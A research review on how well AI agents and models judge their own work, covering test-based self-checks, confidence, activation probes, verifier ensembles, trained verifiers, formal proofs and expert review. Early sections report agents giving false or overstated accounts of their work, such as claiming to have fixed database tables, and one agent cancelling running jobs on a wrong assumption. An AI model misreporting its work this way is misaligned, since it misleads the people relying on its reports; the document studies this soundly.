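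Running tests gives an agent only limited evidence that its work is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B at the moment when the agent's tests first passed. Even when the agent had run the file containing the tests that decided whether its patch was correct, 28% of the patches failed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a feature in stages. Among attempts at the same stage, 52.9% succeeded when the agent's last test passed and 47.9% when it failed. An agent that has misunderstood a request tends to write tests that check for the wrong behavior.

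*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a related explanation for why an agent almost always reported success on business tasks. Faulty code produces an error message, but code that runs correctly while breaking company policy does not.

Agents also overstate their success in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had given to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed missing database tables, but its routine was discarding every command that would have created them. The percentages measure errors in the reports, not how often the work failed.

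### Knowing the task or knowing the attempt

Some agents judge their own work much better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open models answer questions that mostly required long web searches and state their confidence at every step. Confidence barely predicted success halfway through, but at the final step the average ranking score was 0.85. The agents were still overconfident, stating 65% confidence on average when only about a third of their answers were right. Even so, treating every answer with confidence below 90% as a failure caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. This implies that the rule kept about 83% of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones.

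Search questions suit self-checking because a candidate either fits the clues or doesn't. In one question, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% while it tried one clue at a time, then rose to 95% when it found a man who met all of them. An agent that has searched dozens of pages without finding a match has good reason to doubt its answer, whereas a faulty patch can look finished. But Li and colleagues also found scores of 0.79 to 0.87 for three models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, so the kind of task can't be the whole explanation.

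Part of the difference may come from how the studies compare attempts. Li and colleagues compare successes and failures across different questions, so a model can score well by knowing which questions are hard. Cuadron and Gupta's pairs rule that out.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its chance of success at each step of household and shopping tasks simulated in text. After training, the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output ranked steps by chance of success about as well as the trained agent or better, probably because failing runs tend to go on longer.

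### Harder tasks and longer ones

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared an easier and a harder set of command-line tasks. Before starting, each model estimated its chance of solving each task.

| Model | Solved, easier set | Overestimate, easier set | Solved, harder set | Overestimate, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
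| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but not quite enough, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points. By comparison, the weakest model was 25 points more overconfident than the strongest on the easier set.

Qwen3.5-9B was also no worse at picking out its good attempts on the harder tasks. It made 32 attempts at each task and chose the one it rated highest. This recovered 28% of the possible improvement over a random choice on the easier set and 41% on the harder one.

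Averages can hide what happens on the tasks a model almost never solves. On one such task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes, so using its scores to choose an attempt was no better than choosing at random. GLM-5.2, which solved the task in 29 of its own 32 attempts, picked out Qwen3.5-9B's single correct attempt. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed every time. Suvarna and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but they show that a model can approve nearly all of its own failures on a task where a more capable model would not.

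Undetected errors accumulate over a long task even when each part is easy. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same program, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents introduced a new error without detecting it on about 3% to 6% of requests, and this rate did not fall as the chain went on. At 5%, only 36% of chains would finish without an undetected error. The agents seldom fixed these errors later, and requests that followed one failed about twice as often as requests on sound code.

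Some of that increase arises because hard requests tend to come together. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own correct code, the failure rate was 9 to 19 points lower, so the earlier errors caused much of the increase. *FeatureArc* found a similar effect on self-checking. When the agent's tests passed, the work was wrong 28.7% of the time after a successful stage and 75.5% of the time after a failed one. None of these studies varied the length of a task while keeping its difficulty fixed, so they can't show how much length alone weakens an agent's judgement.

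### Research and data analysis

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked agents to improve on published machine-learning methods after removing the original authors' method from the code. In one of 15 runs, an agent running GPT-5 beat the best method it had been given. Its transcripts contain many confident but unsupported remarks. On a task that trains simulated robots, one agent predicted that "Returns should improve substantially" when its scores were near zero. Later it described its system as "in strong state" with an average score of about 17, when the existing method scored 3,395.

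The agent could have run the grading program at any time, but it made each remark just after changing the code or launching a new job, before any result had come back. In another run, Anthropic's Claude Code checked a training log at least six times after the log had stopped updating. It noticed the frozen timestamp, assumed the output was delayed, and waited about eight hours for a job that had crashed. One agent made the opposite mistake when it saw empty logs, concluded that three jobs had failed, and cancelled them. Garikaparthi and colleagues selected these examples from more than 35 runs and did not measure how common such mistakes were.

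A data analysis usually has no test that settles whether its conclusion is right. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) created data with a known answer by taking 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffling every column so that no real relationship remained. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the real and shuffled versions of each dataset 100 times, with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, and scored its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It answered "yes" at least once on every real dataset, but only five of the 11 gave a consistent "yes" that differed clearly from the results on shuffled data.

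A supervising agent read each analysis and its code, and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual share on the real data, and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where there was no effect to find. Most of its estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis. These correlations are low for a fairly easy question, because when an analysis has already given an answer close to 100, there is little room for a rerun to give a more positive one. The supervisor was judging how stable a conclusion was rather than whether it was true, but its estimates were least informative on the shuffled data, where a user most needs a warning.

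### Reading success from internal states

If an agent's stated confidence is unreliable, its activations may be a better guide to whether it succeeded. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) studied three coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. One method averaged the activations from the end of each command over the run and trained a simple classifier on the averages to predict success. A second method measured how much the activations changed from step to step.

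The classifier's ranking scores on runs it hadn't trained on ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Scores based on the average probability of the words the model wrote ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two internal methods also scored 0.03 to 0.14 higher than a stronger method that tracks those probabilities through the run.

Mammen and colleagues trained their classifier on actual outcomes, whereas the Gemma study used the model's own verdicts, so the classifier's success suggests that the activations contain information about whether the work is right. But each model made only one attempt at each task, so the classifier may have learned to recognise hard tasks rather than faulty work. They also didn't compare the classifier with the models' stated confidence. The models were small, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, and no run lasted more than 10 turns.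 The method requires past runs with known outcomes and access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give users of closed models.

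## Strengthen or replace the self-check

Most users can't read a model's activations, so to get a better verdict they have to question the same model differently, train it, or bring in outside help. All of these take more resources than a single check. How much they help depends mostly on the acceptance ratio, which is the rate at which the check accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right before the check by this ratio gives the odds that an accepted answer is right.

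The example verifier from earlier accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its acceptance ratio is 1.5. On a problem with a 10% pass rate, the odds go from 1 in 9 against to 1.5 in 9, and 14% of accepted answers are right. Suppose an answer now has to pass more than one such check:

| Checks an answer must pass | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
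|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81% | 36% | 20% |
| Two, where the second repeats the first | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Six, with independent errors | 53% | 5% | 56% |

Even when the checks are independent, it takes six of them before most accepted answers are right, and by then they have rejected almost half of the correct ones.

Real checks are usually partly independent. Suppose the verifier always accepts half of the wrong answers, because it makes the same mistakes that produced them, and accepts each of the others 20% of the time. A single check then accepts 60% of wrong answers. More checks will filter out the others but none of the answers it always accepts, so precision can't rise above 17%, even if the extra checks reject no correct answers.

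### Repeat the check

The cheapest option is to ask the same model for several verdicts in fresh contexts. Taking the majority verdict works badly when errors are hard to spot. If each check has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a proof, a majority of nine checks will reject the proof only 2% of the time. Rejecting it if any check finds a fault will catch it 87% of the time. But if each check also wrongly finds a fault in 5% of sound proofs, this stricter rule will reject 37% of them.

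Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the two rules on olympiad proofs. Adding checks barely improved majority voting but kept improving the strict rule. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error, so it needs at most seven checks per proof. With a single check, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, accepted about 34% of the flawed proofs and 92% of the correct ones. With the best version, it accepted 18% of the flawed proofs and 85% of the correct ones, which raised the acceptance ratio from 2.7 to 4.6.

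Some of the lost "correct" proofs were wrong. The researchers read 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor faults, and only two rejections were groundless. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were groundless. So the strict rule suits strong models, but a weak model tends to invent faults if it checks a proof often enough.

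The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro write, check and revise proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This raised its score from 13 to 22 out of 42 and used nearly eight times as many tokens. Its score on Problem 3 rose from 0 to full marks, while its scores on Problems 2 and 6 stayed at 0. Repeated checking can therefore help the model solve a problem it fails in a single attempt, but this small test provides no evidence that it helps on problems the model can't solve.

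*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the strict rule to research-level proofs as well, and treats the number of runs as an adjustable setting. Each extra run can only add objections, so more runs catch more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones. A user with plenty of candidate proofs can use many runs, but rejecting a sound proof does much more harm on a hard problem, where only one or two attempts may be right.

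### Prompts aimed at known mistakes

Asking the same question again mostly repeats the same errors, so another option is to vary the question. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* began by studying how gpt-oss-120b accepted flawed olympiad proofs. Sometimes the model went through the flawed argument and agreed with it. At other times it filled a gap with its own argument and then passed the proof as if it had been complete.

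The researchers had a coding agent search for prompts that counter these habits, using 140 flawed proofs and 60 sound ones. One of the resulting prompts uses the gap-filling habit by telling the model to repair the proof and to mark it wrong if it needed repairing. Together, twelve prompts exposed the actual error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest prompt alone exposed it in only 108.

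Some of these prompts rejected more than a third of the sound proofs on their own, so rejecting a proof whenever any prompt found a fault would have been far too harsh. A second search for a balanced set therefore selected a general grading prompt that runs five times and seven specialised prompts that run once each. One specialised prompt, for example, checks that the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses, and another compares what the proof establishes with what the problem asked. The proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

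For the smaller open models, this raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points. These models also gave the same verdict three times in a row more often, by up to 15.9 points. With the ensemble, gpt-oss-120b accepted about 14% of the flawed proofs on one benchmark and rejected about 14% of the sound ones, an acceptance ratio of about 6. The researchers had tuned the prompts on proofs from that benchmark, so this ratio probably overstates the ensemble's performance. But the ensemble also helped on two other benchmarks and with models not used in the tuning.

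Variety among the prompts accounts for much of the ensemble's gain. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the ensemble, even with the voting threshold chosen afterwards to favor it. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

A harsher prompt alone doesn't have the same effect. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model started rejecting correct proofs. Similarly, the bug-finding prompt for coding agents only made GPT more pessimistic.

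These problems are hard, but the researchers did not sort them by how often the verifying model could prove them itself. A model that fills gaps may well need some grasp of the mathematics to notice that it has done so. If so, the prompts would help less on problems beyond its competence.

### Contrast, Measure and Bind

When the models in *Verification Mirage* answered a question about a medical image a second time, they mostly repeated their mistake. The researchers' repair, which they call MirageCheck, asks a narrower question about the image instead. It applies only to answers that the ordinary self-check has accepted, and each step uses the same model in a fresh context:

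1. The model answers the question again without seeing its original answer. The original might be "fluid around the left lung" and the new one "fluid around the right lung".
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side of the chest is the fluid?"
3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
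4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original. It picks the answer that the observation supports. If that is the original answer, the acceptance stands, and otherwise the answer is rejected.

The second answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote. On a subset of the questions, removing the Contrast step lowered balanced accuracy from 58% to 53%.

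Averaged over the six models and five datasets, false acceptance fell from 73% to 40%. But acceptance of right answers also fell, from 84% to 62%, so the acceptance ratio rose only from about 1.15 to 1.6. If a model got 10% of its answers right, this would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 11% to 15%. The procedure takes about nine calls per answer. A majority vote over nine ordinary checks did worse, by about 3 points of balanced accuracy on the two hardest datasets.

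Those two datasets gave different results. On PMC-VQA, where the models answered about 27% of the questions correctly, acceptance fell from 73% to 36% for wrong answers and from 87% to 67% for right ones, so the models got better at telling them apart. On MedXpertQA, where they answered about 23% correctly, acceptance fell from 76% to 42% for wrong answers and from 80% to 46% for right ones, so the procedure only made the models reject more answers of both kinds. MedXpertQA tests expert medical reasoning, and a question about what the image shows may not be enough to settle its answers.

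MirageCheck helped most clearly when models used its verdicts in further attempts. Over five rounds of self-correction, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary check and ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck. The better check prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

### Train the model to check

Training costs far more than prompting and requires access to the model's weights. It also needs reliably graded answers, which are harder to get for harder problems.

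Shao and colleagues made the most progress on the supply problem when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2. They began with 17,503 competition problems and had experts score a sample of the model's proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained the verifier to write an analysis of each proof and score the proof, giving it more reward the closer its score was to the experts'.

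A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while pointing to a fault that wasn't there. The researchers therefore had experts score the analyses too, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so part of the improvement comes from the verifier learning to get high ratings from it.

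When the model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Training therefore gave up to 24% of the reward for an accurate assessment and the other 76% for the proof. If the proof failed, the model could still get some reward by admitting the flaw, but none by claiming success.

As the model improved, its mistakes became too subtle for experts to mark quickly, so the researchers automated the marking:

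1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a fault, several times, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof counts as correct.
5. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped.

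The method relies on the observations that running more analyses makes it likelier that at least one catches a real flaw, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof is labelled "correct", and the next round of training teaches the verifier to accept such flaws.

This project is one of the few with evidence from problems the model failed to solve. Across three competitions (the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam), the model did not fully solve four of the 24 problems. Shao and colleagues report that it typically identified the real faults in its proofs for those four, while its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks. Four problems are too few to estimate a false acceptance rate, but nothing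 suggests that the model approved its failed proofs.

#### Better judgement or more rejection

A team at Nvidia borrowed much of this recipe for its model Nemotron 3 Ultra but dropped the reward for self-assessment. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) also measured how the training affected the model's ability to verify proofs. They compared the original model with one version trained on worked examples, more than half of which showed how to check proofs, and another trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Each version judged each of 300 proofs eight times, and a proof passed only if all eight verdicts were favourable. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided which proofs were correct.

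| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77% | 32% | 2.4 |
| Trained on examples | 31% | 4.5% | 7 |
| Trained by reinforcement | 36% | 12% | 3 |
| Both trained versions, all 16 verdicts | 19% | 1.1% | 17 |

Training on examples cut false acceptance to a seventh of its original rate, but mostly because the model rejected more proofs overall, both correct and incorrect. The signal-detection measure d′, which measures how well a model tells correct proofs from incorrect ones independently of how lenient it is, is about 1.2 for both the original and the trained model. The stricter model is still more useful on a hard problem if the solver can produce enough attempts that some are accepted.

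Requiring both trained versions to agree worked better than using either alone. The version trained on examples accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other version rejected six of them. The original model, which is lenient, would have rejected only two.

The team then ran the combined check on proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It accepted proofs of four problems, all of which received full marks from the official graders. It never accepted a proof of Problem 3 or Problem 6, and the best attempts the team submitted for them scored one point out of seven each. On these six problems, a strict check by versions of a single model separated the problems the system could solve from those it couldn't. The panel's average scores were less reliable because they gave the two failed proofs too much credit, as did the outside jury.

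#### Small models

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a program marks the answers. The model then earns a reward for each correct verdict on a balanced mixture of right and wrong attempts, but none for solving the problems.

On solutions written by another model, the accuracy of the smallest model's verdicts rose from 46% to 62%. The 7-billion model's rose from 64% to 70%, but ordinary training on solving problems, with no practice at checking, raised it to 69%. The models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, which suggests that the two skills overlap considerably.

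The better verdicts added little when the smallest model used them to choose among 32 attempts. Combined with a majority vote, they raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one competition benchmark and 1.4 on another, and did not change it on a third. On AIME 2025 the gain was 3.4 points, which is one extra problem out of 30.

The training also leaves out every problem on which all the attempts failed, because the researchers consider these problems beyond the model's ability and poor practice. Moshkov and colleagues similarly limited their reinforcement learning to problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts. This filtering makes training more efficient, but a model that has only judged solutions to problems it can solve has never had to reject 100 plausible wrong solutions in a row.

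#### From easy problems to hard ones

An important gap in this evidence is whether a trained verifier stays accurate on harder problems. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to judge proofs in ordinary language, and the larger one reached 82.4% accuracy on human-marked proofs it had not trained on. New proofs about as difficult as the training proofs are a weaker test than harder ones.

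The closest thing to a direct test is the drop described earlier, in which a trained Qwen verifier's score fell by more than half between an easier benchmark and the competition problems collected by Pandit and colleagues. However, the solvers were also stronger on the competition problems. A cleaner experiment would train a verifier only on problems below some difficulty level, then measure both of its acceptance rates above that level using the same solver.

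### Use a different verifier

A model from another family does not share all of the solver's mistakes, and Lu and colleagues found that using one as a verifier usually adds more than a self-check does. The verifier must be capable, because weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. The developer of the strongest model therefore cannot use this option where it would matter most, on problems that only that model can attempt.

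Different models also often make the same errors. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.206, so they were worth 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

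Choosing a different kind of model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper decision models as graders. When one of the decision models was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer in 96% of their verdicts, against about 50% expected by chance.

None of these studies sorted its questions by whether the judges could answer them. But correlated errors are probably worse on problems beyond every judge's competence, because all of the judges then have to go by how plausible an answer looks. Moshkov and colleagues found signs of this in both the Nemotron panel and the outside jury. In their audit, the three Nemotron versions approved, in all 24 verdicts, a proof that rested on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a false conclusion. The outside jury rejected that proof but overrated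 the same two olympiad proofs as the Nemotron panel.

*JuryProbe* (2026) therefore treats agreement among judges as suspicious in some cases. It tries to identify the acceptances most likely to rest on shared errors and checks those against evidence, which for a factual claim means looking it up.

### Run code or find a formal proof

Where a program can check an answer, it is usually the best option and takes the least compute. If the program accepts every correct answer and no wrong one, every answer it accepts is correct, however rarely the solver succeeds. A solver that succeeds once in 100 attempts only has to keep trying until an answer passes. This is why GPT-4 did so much better at the game of 24 when a program checked its answers than when it checked them itself.

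A program can check only what somebody has specified. Programs can check equations, puzzles and code that has a thorough set of tests, though tests that an agent writes for its own code can contain the same mistakes as the code. There is usually no program that can check a diagnosis, an essay or the choice of a statistical model.

Formal proof extends the same idea to mathematical arguments. In *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a language model works out an answer in ordinary language, then checks and corrects it up to 30 times. It writes the answer into a formal statement, and a separate model tries to prove that statement in Lean. If the answer is wrong, the statement is normally false and Lean won't accept a proof of it, so a bad self-check wastes effort but normally can't get a wrong answer accepted.

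Many right answers also fail this check. Using open models, Liu and colleagues found that language models reached the right answer on Putnam competition problems more than 80% of the time, while formal provers proved fewer than 10%. Leading systems have since produced Lean proofs of far harder results, but a failed search for a formal proof remains weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The search can also take a lot of computation. Huang, Tang and colleagues point to one system that needed, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for each Putnam problem.

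The formal statement also has to match the question. In a 1962 olympiad problem, the task is to find all the numbers that satisfy an inequality. An established formal version required only a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, not that everything in the range is a solution. Lean would accept a proof of this weaker claim. Liu and colleagues repaired about 15 mismatches in one widely used collection of formal problems and about 20 in another.

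### Ask an expert

Expert review works on almost any kind of answer, but it is limited by cost and the supply of experts. The mathematicians who marked the 200 competition solutions for Pandit and colleagues spent about two and a half hours on each. If 14% of the solutions that reach an expert are right, the expert will read about seven on average to find a correct one, which takes more than two working days.

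Experts also miss errors. Human graders had given full marks to all the proofs in which GPT-5 and Gemini found critical errors. Having the model list the specific faults it suspects before the expert starts reviewing can help with both problems.

### Choose by pass rate

A user has to estimate the pass rate on a new problem from similar problems with known answers, and can measure the check's acceptance ratio on the same problems. In the table below, 1.5 is the example verifier's ratio, 6 is roughly what gpt-oss-120b reached with the prompt ensemble, and 17 is what the strictest Nemotron panel reached.

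| Pass rate on similar problems | Accepted answers that are right, ratio 1.5 | Ratio 6 | Ratio 17 | Use of the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 98% | 99% | Accept |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 94% | Rank, or accept if the measured ratio is high enough |
| 10% | 14% | 40% | 65% | Rank only |
| 1% or less | 1% | 6% | 15% | Ignore acceptances |

The cut-offs are rules of thumb that follow from the arithmetic, and a user who can tolerate more errors can move them.

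When the pass rate is about 90% or more, a user can accept the answers the check accepts, mainly because the solver is usually right. Rejections are less reliable. At this pass rate, 69% of the answers the example verifier rejects are correct, so a rejection is a reason to try again or look more closely.

When the pass rate is between about 10% and 90%, the check is useful for choosing between attempts and for deciding which to read first. At 10%, an expert who reads only the answers that the example verifier accepts will find a correct one after about seven on average, compared with ten without the check. A user should first confirm that the check beats a majority vote over the attempts, which needs no extra model calls. Accepting answers without further review makes sense only if the verifier's measured ratio, its acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong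 ones, is high enough for the precision the task needs. For 90% precision, the ratio has to be 9 at a pass rate of 50%, and 81 at a pass rate of 10%.

**Pass rate of a few percent or less.** Here an acceptance should count as almost no evidence that an answer is correct. There are too few correct attempts to measure the ratio, and researchers have sometimes found it close to 1 on such problems. For example, a Qwen agent approved 31 of its 32 attempts at a task it had solved once. A strict panel may do better, but it also rejects many correct answers. The Nemotron panel accepts 19% of correct proofs, so a solver with a 1% pass rate would need more than 500 attempts, on average, to get one correct proof accepted.

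A model's rejection of its own answer can still be useful on problems beyond its competence if the model identifies a fault that somebody can confirm. Otherwise, checking the answer takes a program, a formal proof or an expert. If none is available, the user should treat the answer as unchecked, however many times the model has approved it.
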